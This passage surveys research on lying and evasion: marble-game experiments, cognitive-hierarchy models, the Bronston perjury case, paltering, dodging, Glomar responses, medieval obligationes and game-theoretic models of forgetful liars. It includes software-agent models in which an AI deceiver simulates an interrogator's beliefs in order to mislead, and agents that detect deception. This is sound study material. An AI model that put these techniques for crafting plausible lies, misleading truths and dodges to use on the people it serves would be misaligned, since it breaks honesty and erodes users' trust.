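The calculations so far describe what a speaker should do. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) tested whether people do anything similar. In the first experiment, 212 students played 100 rounds of a game, alternating between speaker and questioner. They thought they were playing another person, but their opponent was a computer.

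Both players see a box of red and blue marbles. The speaker draws ten at random, out of the questioner's sight, and reports how many are red. The questioner can accept the report or reject it as a lie. In one version of the game, the speaker gets a point for each red marble she reports and the questioner gets a point for each blue one. If the questioner catches a lie, he gains 5 points instead and the speaker loses 5. If he rejects a true report, the speaker keeps her points and he takes a 5-point penalty.

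Suppose the speaker draws four red marbles. If she reports four and the questioner accepts it, she finishes the round 2 points behind. If she reports seven, she finishes 4 points ahead if he believes her and 10 behind if he doesn't. Oey and colleagues told the students to win by as many points as possible, so the lie is worth telling if she thinks the chance of being caught is below 6/14, or about 43%. By the same scoring, the questioner should reject a report of seven if he thinks the chance it is a lie is above 5/19, or about 26%.

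To estimate these chances, the players must consider what is in the box. If 80% of the marbles are red, 88% of honest draws contain seven or more red ones, compared with fewer than one in a thousand if only 20% are red. Oey and colleagues gave different students boxes with different proportions, and reversed the scoring for some of them so that the speaker gained from blue marbles.

| Red marbles in the box | Average false report when the speaker gains from red | Average false report when the speaker gains from blue | Report questioners were likeliest to accept when the speaker gains from red | Report questioners were likeliest to accept when the speaker gains from blue |
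|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 3.64 | 2.52 | 5.36 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 5.00 | 3.61 | 6.64 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 5.52 | 4.59 | 7.05 |

The averages for false reports are estimates for a speaker who had drawn five red marbles. People told bigger lies when the contents of the box made them more plausible. Oey and colleagues compared this result with the predictions of simpler theories. If people lied by adding a small amount that their conscience could tolerate, the contents of the box wouldn't matter. The contents also wouldn't matter to a speaker who thought the questioner rejected reports at random, because she should then claim ten red marbles every time. The students also lied more often when they had more to gain. When red marbles earned points, each extra red marble they drew reduced their odds of lying by about a quarter.

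Questioners considered both the mix of marbles in the box and the speaker's motive. When half the marbles were red, they should have expected a typical draw to contain five red marbles. But they were most likely to accept a report of 3.61 red marbles when the speaker gained from red ones, and 6.64 when she gained from blue ones.

In the table, speakers who gained from red marbles gave an average false report of 4.80 with the 20% box, which looks odd because it is slightly below the five they had drawn. Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie because they couldn't tell what the speaker intended, so the averages may include some honest mistakes.

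### Whose beliefs the liar considers

Both players in the first experiment saw the same box, so a speaker might have told plausible lies just by saying what seemed likely to her, without thinking about the questioner. In the second experiment, Oey and colleagues separated the two possibilities by showing the questioner only part of the box. The speaker saw the whole box and knew which part the questioner could see. In some rounds the whole box was 20% red while the questioner's part was 80% red, so a report of seven would seem reasonable to him even though the speaker knew it was very unlikely.

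The 258 students in the study mostly fitted their lies to what the questioner could see. The proportion of red marbles in the part of the box he could see accounted for about 12% of the variation in the size of their lies, while the proportion in the whole box accounted for about 0.3%. The students also lied more often when the questioner's view made a big lie easier to believe.

This is better evidence of theory of mind than the first experiment provided, because a speaker who relied only on her own beliefs would have told different lies. But the students weren't perfect at taking the questioner's view. When Oey and colleagues asked them what the questioner would think was in the box, their answers shifted slightly towards what they could see themselves.

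The game also made the task easier than usual. The students played both parts in turn, which may have reminded them to consider the other side, and they could see exactly what the questioner saw, which a suspect usually can't. Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke, in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production*, propose that a liar in the suspect's position considers what private information the listener might have. In the calculation, she would work out how the questioner would react to each lie under each possibility and give more weight to the likelier possibilities.

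### How many steps ahead to think

When two people are trying to cooperate, their predictions about each other tend to settle. Oey and colleagues point out that opponents' predictions may cycle instead, like those of the adult and the child who keep changing their minds about wrong guesses. To avoid this in their model, they assume that each player thinks only a limited number of steps ahead and is unsure how many steps the opponent will take.

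The idea that questioners differ in how many steps ahead they think comes from the cognitive hierarchy, an account Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004. A questioner who thinks no steps ahead rejects reports at random. A questioner who thinks one step ahead expects the speaker to assume that he rejects at random, and therefore to tell big lies. The speaker doesn't know which kind of questioner she faces, so she chooses the report that does best against a mixture of them.

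Across a range of games, people seem to think an average of about 1.5 steps ahead. The model uses a Poisson distribution, a standard way to describe how counts vary, so about 22% of people would take no steps, 33% one, 25% two and 19% three or more. Oey and colleagues conclude that the players in their marble game took at least two steps, because speakers considered the questioner's beliefs and questioners considered the speaker's goals. The experiments can't show whether anyone went further. The results are also averages over many people, some of whom may not have reasoned this way.

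Thinking further ahead isn't always better. A child may say "I don't know" because they expect an adult to be suspicious of a wrong guess. If the adult never had that suspicion, the child has thought one step too far. Players in hidden-role games such as Mafia face a longer version of this problem, because some of them have to conceal which side they are on while the others try to find out. One computer model of such games stops at second-order reasoning because deeper levels add little. Its agents learn whole sequences of actions that fully or partly mislead the other players, rather than just choosing between telling the truth and lying.

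Deeper reasoning may still be an advantage over a longer period. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* uses an evolutionary game to study deception and investigation in societies whose members reason about one another at different depths. According to its subtitle, deception "drives the emergence of higher-level" theory of mind.

Someone who thinks fewer steps ahead than an opponent is at a serious disadvantage. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* that the shallower thinker can't correctly infer the deeper one's intentions in models of this kind. But she can notice that something is wrong. Suppose the adult in the quiz room questions 200 children, half of whom looked. Based on the proportions in the first table, she expects about 38 wrong guesses. If all the children who looked deliberately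 guess wrong, she will hear about 128. She may not know why, but she can tell that her expectations about how children behave are mistaken.

Alon and colleagues built computer agents that watch for mismatches like this. When an agent finds one, it stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and acts defensively, for example by quitting a game it would otherwise continue. In tests on two games, outcomes were fairer and opponents who reasoned more deeply exploited the agents less. An opponent who thinks far enough ahead can take the agent's mismatch detector into account, but it still limits how much she can exploit the agent. Alon and colleagues also note that an oversensitive detector would produce false alarms, which would hurt honest speakers whose answers happen to be unusual.

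### A truthful answer that deceives

The models so far use probabilities. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) uses logic for much of the same task, which makes each step of the speaker's prediction explicit. It describes two software agents, a Deceiver called Donald and an Interrogator called Ivan. Before answering Ivan's question, Donald simulates what Ivan will conclude from each possible answer.

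Suppose Donald is selling a used car that he knows is unreliable and has had several previous owners. He wants Ivan to think it is reliable. Ivan believes that a car with only one previous owner will be reliable, and he asks whether this one has had only one. Donald predicts that if he says no, Ivan will believe him and won't conclude that the car is reliable. If he says yes, Ivan will believe that too and will conclude that the car is reliable. Donald therefore chooses to lie, if the lie is likely enough to work.

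To estimate its chance of success, Donald multiplies three numbers. They are Ivan's trust in him, his own skill at reading that trust, and his confidence that he understands Ivan's beliefs. In the example that Sarkadi and colleagues work through, the numbers are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8:

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26

A reckless Donald lies if the result is at least 0.25, while a cautious Donald lies only if it is at least 0.75. A credulous Ivan believes an answer if his trust is at least 0.25. A sceptical Ivan believes it only if his trust is at least 0.75, and otherwise believes the opposite.

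| | Donald's answer | What a sceptical Ivan believes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless Donald | Yes, it has had only one owner | It has had several | The lie fails |
| Cautious Donald | No, it has had several | It has had only one | Ivan wrongly thinks the car is reliable |

The cautious Donald tells the truth because he expects a lie to fail, but Ivan still ends up with the false belief Donald would have liked to give him. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception, and conclude that sceptical questioners can deceive themselves.

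The warning is sensible, but the result depends on how the model represents distrust. A questioner who doubts an answer can remain unsure, but Ivan has to believe either the answer or its opposite. If his trust is the probability that Donald's answer is true, a sceptical Ivan with a trust of 0.7 would reject an answer that he thought was probably correct. A questioner who used Bayes' theorem would believe the opposite only if he thought Donald was more likely to give that answer when it was false, by enough to outweigh what he already believed.

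Donald always begins by imagining that Ivan believes him, and uses Ivan's distrust only to estimate whether a lie is worth the risk. He never imagines what a distrustful Ivan would conclude from the truth. To deliberately mislead Ivan with a truthful answer, as the captured soldier did when he told his captors where the tanks were, Donald would have to predict that Ivan would take it for a lie. Sarkadi and colleagues say this would require a higher order of theory of mind than their agents have.

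## Choosing between a lie, a misleading truth, a dodge and a refusal

A speaker who has predicted what the questioner will conclude still has to choose a reply. The reply that makes the best impression now may do the most damage if the questioner sees through it. Suppose a job interviewer asks a candidate, "How many other offers do you have?" She has none, but two other firms have interviewed her and haven't decided yet. She would like him to think he has competition, because he might then offer a higher salary.

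| Reply | What the interviewer may conclude | What it commits her to | Cost if he sees through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't have any yet." | She has no offers, perhaps because nobody wants her | Nothing she has to defend | None, but she has less to bargain with |
| "None yet. Two other firms are still deciding." | She has no offers but may get some | Nothing she has to defend | None |
| "Two." | She has strong alternatives | Two offers she may have to describe | She is a liar |
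| "I've been talking to two other firms." | She probably has an offer or expects one | Only the fact that she has talked to them | She misled him |
| "Are you planning to make me one?" | She is keen to know where she stands | Nothing | He asks again |
| "I'd rather not discuss other firms." | She may have no offers | Refusing similar questions | She was hiding something |

She mentions the two firms in an honest reply and in a misleading one. The honest version includes the word "none".

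### Honest answers

The interviewer's question presupposes that the candidate has other offers. If she says "I don't have any yet", she corrects this and has no lie to keep up. But he may wrongly conclude that other employers have rejected her. She can prevent this by adding that two firms are still deciding.

To head off a false conclusion, a speaker has to guess which one the questioner is likely to draw. If she guesses wrong, she may give him a suspicion he didn't have. For example, saying "It's not because anyone turned me down" might make an interviewer wonder about rejections for the first time. It is probably safer to state a fact that would dispel the suspicion than to deny it.

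A lie helps her bargaining position more if he believes it. "Two" also answers the question directly, so he has no obvious reason to ask again. But he may ask which firms they are, and he may know someone at one of them.

### Bronston's Swiss bank account

The best-known legal case about a misleading truth began in June 1966, when the film producer Samuel Bronston answered questions under oath about his company's assets at a bankruptcy hearing. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and Bronston said no. When the lawyer asked whether he had ever had one, Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." The lawyer then asked about nominees, people who might have held accounts for him.

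Everything Bronston said was true. But he had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, with deposits and cheques totalling more than $180,000, and closed it before the hearing.

In a footnote to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bronston v. United States* (1973), Chief Justice Warren Burger explained why the lawyer might have taken this answer as a denial. Competent witnesses don't usually bring up irrelevant facts, so a questioner looks for a reason Bronston mentioned the company's account. It would be relevant if he meant that the company had an account and he did not. Grice would have called this implied denial an implicature.

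A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and a divided appeals court upheld the verdict. The appeals court considered the question unambiguous and said the jury was entitled to find that he had meant to deny having a personal account (*United States v. Bronston*, vLex).

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The perjury law applies to a witness who "states" something he does not believe, and Burger pointed out that it does not mention implying. He accepted that people might reasonably hear a denial in Bronston's words in casual conversation. But he thought a lawyer at a hearing had the job of noticing that the answer did not fit the question and pressing for a direct answer, which would have taken only one more question.

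The government argued that answers like Bronston's are especially likely to mislead. Burger replied that a questioner has to notice the mismatch between question and answer before he can infer the unspoken denial, and if he notices it, he should ask again. This is more convincing as a rule for lawyers than as psychology, because people can fill in what a speaker seems to mean without noticing.

Burger also worried about honest witnesses. Nervous people often misunderstand a question or give an answer that doesn't quite fit it. If juries could convict them for what their answers implied, they might be afraid to testify.

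The ruling is not a general licence to mislead. Burger noted that fraud law is stricter about true statements that create a false impression, because a fraudster chooses which facts to present, while lawyers and judges largely control what a witness discloses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1753. Perjury Cases*, an archived guide for prosecutors, repeats the court's rule that evasive but literally true answers do not violate the perjury statute.

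Bronston's answer worked only because the lawyer moved on. If the lawyer had asked, "Have you personally ever had an account in a Swiss bank?", Bronston would have had to admit it, lie or refuse to answer.

### Whether misleading is better than lying

Many people feel that misleading someone with a true statement is less wrong than lying. One reason is that the hearer draws the false conclusion himself and so seems partly responsible for it.

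The philosopher Jennifer Saul challenges this view in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). In one of her examples, a man wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, he truthfully says he didn't. He seems to have behaved no better than if he had lied. Saul argues that misleading is not in general morally better than lying, though she allows that settings such as courts may be exceptions.

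A defender of the distinction could reply that murder is so serious that it hides any small difference between lying and misleading. The difference may be easier to see in the job interview. If the candidate says she has been talking to two other firms, the interviewer can ask whether either has made an offer, and she can still answer honestly without contradicting herself, which she couldn't do if she had claimed two offers. But this helps only an interviewer who thinks to ask. The guest with the allergy had already asked, and had no reason to ask again.

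In *Lying and Insincerity* (2018), the philosopher Andreas Stokke argues that what a speaker says, and therefore whether she lies or only misleads, depends partly on the question she is addressing. Burger made a similar point about an example the trial judge had given the jury, in which a man who has entered a shop 50 times in one day is asked how many times he went in and says five. The judge called this technically true, since anyone who has gone in 50 times has also gone in five times. Burger doubted it, because an answer has to be judged against the question. If the shop gave a discount after five visits and someone asked whether the man qualified, "I've been in five times" would be much easier to defend.

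### What misleading truths gain and cost

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, compared misleading truths with lies in a series of negotiation experiments. In one, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. When the students asked whether the buyer planned to develop it commercially, some buyers admitted that they did, some falsely claimed they would build housing, and some gave the true but misleading answer, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

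| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial development | Lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, once sellers knew the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Misleading truth | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

None of the differences between the misleading truth and the lie was statistically significant. The sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally before they learned the buyer's real plans.

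People who mislead tend to underestimate how badly the other person will take it. In an online negotiation experiment with 98 pairs, Rogers and colleagues told some buyers to avoid a direct answer but say something factually correct. These buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8. When they reached a deal, buyers told to mislead made 16% more profit than those told to be honest. But 15% of their negotiations failed, compared with 2% for the others, so overall the two groups earned almost the same. The difference in failure rates was no longer significant when the researchers grouped buyers by what they had actually said rather than by their instructions.

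Speakers will accept worse odds to avoid a literal lie. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, and could earn a dollar if it sold. When the buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems, they could tell the truth and have a 30% chance of a sale. Some could instead mislead the buyer by saying that the car had started easily in freezing weather, which gave them a 60% chance, and 71% of them did so. Others could tell an outright lie, which gave them an 80% chance, but only 55% of them did.

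A misleading truth seems worse when it answers a direct question. Rogers and colleagues asked 255 people to imagine that they had misled a buyer about a car's engine. The participants rated their own conduct at 2.74 out of 7 if the buyer had asked about the engine and 3.41 if he had not.

In a separate survey of 184 executives, 52% said they used misleading truths in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said the same of lies. These data call for caution because Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, was later accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her collaborators record where the data came from, three of the other four authors say she was involved in collecting the survey data but not the experimental data, and the fourth doesn't know.

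### Answering a different question

Bronston's reply was also a dodge, because the lawyer had asked about him and he answered about his company. Rogers and Norton, in *The Artful Dodger*, tested how often people notice this sort of switch. They recorded a mock political debate in which they varied the question but kept one speaker's answer, about universal health care, the same. Listeners then had to pick which of four topics he had been asked about.

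Among listeners given no special instructions, 88% picked the right question when the speaker had been asked about health care, but only 39% did when he had been asked about illegal drugs. Across the whole experiment of 333 people, 40% of those who heard the drug question thought it had been about health care. Among listeners told to watch for whether the speakers answered their questions, 69% remembered the drug question.

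A second experiment, with 243 people, added a question about the War on Terror. This topic was too far from health care for the dodge to go unnoticed, and 70% of listeners remembered the question. Listeners who heard this version rated the speaker 2.75 out of 6 for qualities such as honesty and likeability, compared with 3.28 when he dodged the question about drugs and 3.46 when he answered the question asked. In a third experiment, the speaker was rated higher for a smooth answer to the wrong question (3.24) than for a hesitant answer to the right one (2.78). So a speaker who struggles honestly with a hard question may make a worse impression than one who smoothly answers a different one.

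A dodge is also easy to expose. When Rogers and Norton kept the question on the screen while the speaker talked, the share of viewers who remembered the question about drugs rose from 39% to 88%.

These listeners were all onlookers. The questioner has more reason to remember the question, and a hostile one is already listening for evasions, so dodges probably work less well on him. That may not matter to a politician in a debate if he wants to persuade the voters watching, but a suspect in a police interview has no such audience.

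Dodging a question under oath can have serious consequences, even after *Bronston*. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *Artful Dodging in the Courtroom*, describe a rambling answer the baseball player Barry Bonds gave about growing up as the child of a famous father. A jury convicted him of obstructing justice because of that answer, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2015.

### Answering with a question

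The job candidate can also dodge by asking, "Are you planning to make me one?" Bitterly and Schweitzer call this tactic deflection, and studied it in eight experiments in *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2020). According to HKUST (2022), the Hong Kong university where Bitterly works, five studies with more than 2,000 participants used an imaginary art sale. Participants were selling a painting and knew they could charge more if the buyer already owned another piece from the same collection, so they asked whether he did. Some buyers admitted it, some lied, some declined to say, and some asked, "How much do you want for this piece?"

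| Buyer's reply | Price | Effect on trust and liking |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Highest | Sellers liked and trusted him |
| Refusal | Lower than for the truth | Sellers liked and trusted him less |
| Deflection | Lower than for the truth | Better than a refusal |
| Lie | Lower than for deflection | Much less trust once sellers found out |

Bitterly and Schweitzer attribute these results to the motive that questioners infer. A buyer who asks about the price seems to want information, while one who declines to answer seems to want to hide it. Deflection sometimes worked better than honesty, such as when the question was about something untrustworthy the speaker had done.

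Deflection relies on the questioner not asking again. Bitterly told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that most people in the studies never returned to their original question, even when they had money at stake. A police interrogator or a barrister is much more likely to return to it. If the interviewer replies, "Possibly, but do you have any others?", the candidate has gained only a few seconds, and deflecting again would make it obvious that she is avoiding the question.

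### Questions with no safe answer

Political interviewers often ask questions to which every direct answer does the politician some damage. For example, an interviewer might ask a minister whether she would like to be prime minister if the present one resigned. She seems disloyal if she says yes, may have to break her word later if she says no, and seems indecisive if she says she doesn't know.

The psychologist Peter Bull and his colleagues analysed questions like this in interviews from the 1992 British general election. In *Why politicians are three-faced* (1996), they argue that a politician has to protect her own reputation, her party's, and those of people she supports or depends on. They predict that she will answer directly if one of the answers is safe, and equivocate if none is. A dodge may therefore show only that the question was a trap, since a politician with nothing to hide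 would have the same reason to avoid it.

How the minister avoids the question still matters. *Answers and evasions* (Clayman, 2001) distinguishes open from covert resistance in broadcast interviews. People who resist openly try to limit the damage, while people who resist covertly try to make their resistance less noticeable. The minister could say openly, "I won't speculate about that, because the prime minister isn't going anywhere." This admits that she isn't answering but gives a reason. Or she could change the subject covertly by saying, "What I'd like is for this government to succeed." This sounds more like an answer, but the interviewer can embarrass her by pointing out that it isn't one.

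### When silence gives the answer away

Openly declining to answer is honest, but Schweitzer told Knowledge at Wharton that it also signals something. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how much a refusal can reveal when the speaker can prove the truth or keep quiet, but can't lie.

Suppose an employer asks five graduates for their exam marks, which are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Each can show a certificate or decline, and each wants the employer to think their mark is as high as possible. The employer knows the five marks but not who got which.

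1. If all five were expected to decline, the employer would assume that anyone who did so had the average mark, 60. The graduates with 70 and 80 would do better to show their certificates.
2. The employer would then know that anyone who declined had 40, 50 or 60, with an average of 50. The graduate with 60 would do better to show it.
3. That leaves 40 and 50, with an average of 45, so the graduate with 50 shows it too.
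4. Only the graduate with 40 has nothing to gain by showing a certificate. The employer can therefore read silence as a mark of 40.

In what economists call unravelling, each graduate who answers makes silence look worse for the rest, until staying silent reveals as much as answering.

The argument depends on the employer being sure that everyone has a certificate to show. If some people have an innocent reason for silence, silence is safer for others too. Suppose there are ten graduates, two with each mark, and one of each pair is still waiting for a certificate. Those five have to stay silent whatever their marks. If the graduates with certificates for 40 and 50 also stay silent, the average mark among the seven silent graduates is about 56. The graduate who could prove 50 is now better off staying silent, but the one who could prove 60 is still better off showing the certificate, so the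 process stops there.

Unravelling also requires proof. The job candidate can say that she has no offers, but she can't easily prove it, and an innocent suspect may be unable to prove where he was. The questioner also has to think the argument through, and many don't. Even so, if a candidate would have boasted about good offers had she received any, declining to discuss the subject suggests that she hasn't.

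### Neither confirming nor denying

A speaker can create an innocent reason for silence by always refusing to answer a certain kind of question, whatever the truth is. Governments often do this by saying they can "neither confirm nor deny" something. In the United States, this is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship at the centre of a 1970s dispute over CIA records.

Consider a police press officer whom journalists ask 100 times, about different politicians, whether the police are investigating them. In ten cases they are.

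| When the press officer refuses to answer | Refusals | Chance that a refusal means there is an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Only when there is an investigation | 10 | 100% |
| Also in half of the other cases | 55 | 18% |
| Every time | 100 | 10% |

If she refuses every time, a refusal tells the journalists nothing, and their estimate stays at one in ten.

The policy is hardest to keep when there is nothing to hide. In 90 cases she could truthfully say no, and an innocent politician might beg her to. A single denial would do little immediate harm, but each one makes journalists more suspicious of the next refusal. If she denied every false rumour, she would be back in the first row of the table. To protect ten investigations, she has to leave 90 innocent people under some suspicion, and it is reasonable to ask whether the secrecy is worth that.

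A fixed policy also has to be believable. Journalists can check the press officer's past replies and see that she refused even when there turned out to be nothing to hide. The job candidate could say that she never discusses other firms, but that would be true only if she stayed quiet even when she had three excellent offers. Her interviewer has never seen her in that position and may well doubt that she would stay quiet.

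## Keeping answers consistent through follow-up questions

If the job candidate claims to have two other offers, the interviewer can ask who made them, what they would pay and when she has to decide. Each answer is a further claim that has to fit the others and the true things she has said. If she mentioned earlier that she only started applying last week, two offers look unlikely.

True statements can't contradict one another, so a speaker who tells the truth and remembers it correctly will be consistent without trying. A liar has to work out what follows from the lie, and medieval logicians turned this task into a game.

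### A medieval game

In the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, European logicians wrote treatises on *obligationes*, disputations between an opponent and a respondent. *Medieval Disputationes de obligationibus as Formal Dialogue Systems* (Uckelman, 2012) describes how they worked. In the most common version, the opponent begins with a statement called the positum, which is usually false and which both players know to be false. If the respondent accepts it, he has to defend it until the opponent calls time. The opponent puts forward further statements, and the respondent must grant each one, deny it, or doubt it, which means saying that he doesn't know whether it is true. The opponent tries to lead him into an avoidable contradiction. No record of an actual disputation was known when Uckelman wrote, and historians still disagree about what the game was for.

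The philosopher Dutilh Novaes (2010), in *A deontic-pragmatic interpretation of obligationes*, treats the game as a model of how commitments spread. A speaker who grants a statement is committed to everything that follows from it, whether or not he has noticed. In her notation, Γ is the set of statements the respondent is committed to so far. It contains the positum, everything he has granted and the opposite of everything he has denied. When the opponent puts forward a new statement, the respondent should follow these rules. Logicians were already using much the same ones in the early thirteenth century, and the English logician Walter Burley gave the standard version in about 1302:

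1. If the statement follows from Γ, grant it, even if it is false.
2. If the statement contradicts Γ, deny it, even if it is true.
3. If it does neither, answer from common knowledge. Grant it if it is true, deny it if it is false and doubt it if you don't know.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* gives a short round that shows how easily a respondent can make a mistake. The respondent is neither in Rome nor a bishop.

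| Opponent's statement | Correct answer | Reason | Careless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are in Rome." | Accept | This is the positum | Accept |
| "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop." | Grant | It doesn't follow from the positum or contradict it, and it is true because he is not in Rome | Grant |
| "You are a bishop." | Grant | It follows from the two statements above | Deny |

The careless respondent denies being a bishop because he isn't one. But he has now said that he is in Rome, that he is either not in Rome or a bishop, and that he is not a bishop. These can't all be true. His last two answers were truthful, but together they contradict the false statement he began with.

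The order of the statements matters under Burley's rules. If the opponent had put the bishop statement straight after the positum, the respondent would have been right to deny it, because being in Rome has nothing to do with being a bishop. He would then have had to deny the "or" statement, although it is true. Uckelman shows that the opponent can use the same device to make the respondent grant any statement that is consistent with a false positum.

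A police officer can do something similar with ordinary facts. Suppose a suspect falsely says that he spent the evening in the library. The officer asks whether the library scans the card of everyone who goes in, and the suspect truthfully says that it does. He is now committed to the claim that the library has a record of his visit. In the medieval game he could grant this and carry on, because only consistency counts, but the officer can call the library to check.

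### Why "I don't know" is also a commitment

Dutilh Novaes argues that doubting a statement restricts later answers much as granting or denying it does. Suppose a suspect says he doesn't know whether anyone was in the office that evening. He can't later say that a lecturer was working there, because that would mean someone was, or that the whole building was empty, because that would mean nobody was.

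In general, someone who doubts a statement must also doubt its opposite, and must not grant anything that implies the statement or deny anything that follows from it. "Announcing that you do not know something is announcing a substantial piece of information!" she writes. Feigned ignorance is therefore a lie that has to be kept up like any other. For example, a child who pretends not to know the answer to the quiz question has to answer later questions as if she didn't know it.

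### Two ways to keep up a lie

Some logicians did not want the order of the questions to affect the answers. Richard Kilvington thought the respondent should answer as he would if the positum were true. If the respondent were in Rome, he still wouldn't be a bishop, so he should deny both the "or" statement and the statement that he is a bishop, whichever comes first. Roger Swyneshed, writing in the 1330s, judged each statement against the positum alone and ignored the other answers. He accepted that a respondent could then grant an "or" statement and deny both its parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burley's approach had become the usual one by the end of the fourteenth century.

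Burley and Kilvington in effect describe different ways to keep up a lie. A liar who follows Burley remembers everything she has said and checks each new answer against it, while one who follows Kilvington imagines that the lie is true and describes what she would have seen and done. Kilvington's method is much like the advice to the child in the quiz room to ask herself what she would say if she hadn't looked.

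Imagining a scene is probably easier for a liar than checking each answer against a growing list of earlier answers, because one scene can supply many answers that fit together. But the liar will repeat an answer consistently only if he imagines the same scene again. If an officer asks what a suspect was reading in the library and asks again an hour later, the suspect needs to remember the title he made up.

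### When liars forget what they said

Detectives often ask suspects to tell the same story several times, on the theory that people remember real events better than invented ones. In *Communication with forgetful liars*, Jehiel (2021) uses game theory to work out how much a questioner can learn this way.

In his model, a suspect's true position is a number from 0 (fully guilty) to 1 (completely innocent). The questioner asks him for it twice and then makes her own estimate, which he wants to be as high as possible. He always knows the truth and remembers if he told it the first time, but if he lied, he forgets which lie he told. He knows only the overall mix of lies people tell, not who tells which, and he assumes his own lie was drawn from that mix. If his two answers conflict in a way the questioner never expects, she puts her estimate at 0.

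Suppose this suspect's true innocence is 0.4, where 1 is complete innocence, and the usual lie is to claim 1. He might like to claim 0.9, but by the second question he would forget having done so, assume he had told the usual lie, and contradict himself by claiming 1. So he can safely tell only the truth or the usual lie.

To choose between them, he has to predict what the questioner will conclude from a claim of complete innocence. Suppose there are 11 equally likely figures (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), and the suspects at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all claim to be completely innocent. The questioner can't tell them from the suspect who really is, so her best estimate for anyone who makes the claim is the average of the five:

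(0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 1)/5 = 0.32

This is better than the truth for a suspect at 0.3 or below and worse for one at 0.4 or above, so every suspect at 0.4 or above tells the truth. If the possible figures are spaced more closely, even fewer suspects lie.

| Equally likely figures | Suspects who claim complete innocence falsely | Questioner's estimate for anyone who claims it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 (36%) | 0.32 |
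| 101 | 13 (13%) | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 44 (4%) | 0.04 |

When there are more possible figures, a smaller share of suspects is completely innocent, so claiming complete innocence lowers the questioner's opinion of a suspect. Jehiel proves that as the range becomes finer, with no figure much more likely than any other, the questioner learns almost the exact truth in every equilibrium in which suspects don't choose their answers at random. She would learn nothing if she could ask only once, or if liars remembered their lies.

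No suspect contradicts himself in these equilibria. The risk of contradiction is enough to make most suspects honest. Jehiel also describes equilibria in which liars choose at random among several lies. Some then contradict themselves and do worse than liars whose stories happen to match.

The result also holds for some speakers who want to exaggerate only a little, like the daughter who wants her parent to overestimate her revision by an hour. With a perfect memory, she can credibly report only a broad range. If she forgot her lies and the parent asked twice, the parent could learn almost exactly how long she had revised.

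### Where repeated questioning fails

In the model, a completely innocent suspect tells the truth and still gets an estimate of 0.32, or 0.04 in the finest version. This barely affects the questioner's average accuracy because such suspects are rare in the model, but they are presumably much more common in real police interviews. If half of all suspects were completely innocent and the rest were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same calculation would give an equilibrium where everyone below about 0.73 claims to be completely innocent. The questioner would estimate 0.73 for all of them, along with the people who really are innocent. She would then learn little about most of the guilty by repeating the question.

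Repeating a question also fails against a liar who knows his own habits. Someone who knows that he always reports 0.2 as 0.8 can work out what he said, even if he doesn't remember saying it. If all suspects had such habits, the questioner might have no better an estimate than if she hadn't asked. Jehiel therefore thinks his main result fits people who are rarely in this position better than those with a lot of practice.

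Jehiel also concedes that a suspect is unlikely to forget that he claimed to be innocent. The suspect is more likely to forget the details, so Jehiel extends the model to a story with two details. Suppose a dishonest employee has to report the hours he worked on Monday and on Tuesday, and his employer cares about the total. Later she asks again about one of the days. If she always asks about Monday, employees who lie can all claim that they did nothing on Monday and put whatever total they like on Tuesday, so they will always know what to repeat. If she chooses the day at random, this no longer works. The safe lie is then to claim the same number of hours for both days, and only one false total is possible in equilibrium.

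A questioner should therefore vary what she asks about. Jehiel connects this to a 2008 experiment that found benefits in asking suspects to recall events in reverse order.

She also should not promise to believe any story that stays the same. If suspects knew that she would accept two matching claims of complete innocence, they could all make them, so she has to be free to distrust a claim because so many liars make it.

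### Questions that hide their purpose

A liar with a perfect memory may still not know which combination of answers will satisfy the questioner. Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) show in *Complex Questionnaires* how a questioner can exploit this.

In one example, the questioner wants to accept scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history, but she can't check their interests. If she asks about each field directly, a liar who knows something about the people she has accepted may notice that any of them who says no to one field says yes to the other two. Knowing this pattern is enough for the liar to give an acceptable set of answers every time.

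Suppose the questioner asks instead about three books. Only people interested in both law and economics know the first, only people interested in both law and history know the second, and only people interested in both economics and history know the third. A scholar interested in exactly two of the fields knows one book, and a scholar interested in all three knows every book. Anyone else knows none. The acceptable answers are therefore one yes or three.

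This pattern is harder to spot. Among the people she accepts, some who know the first book also know the second and some don't, and the same is true of any other pair of books. A liar who looks for links between two questions at a time will find none. If he answers at random, four of the eight possible sets of answers will get him accepted, so he has a one in two chance.

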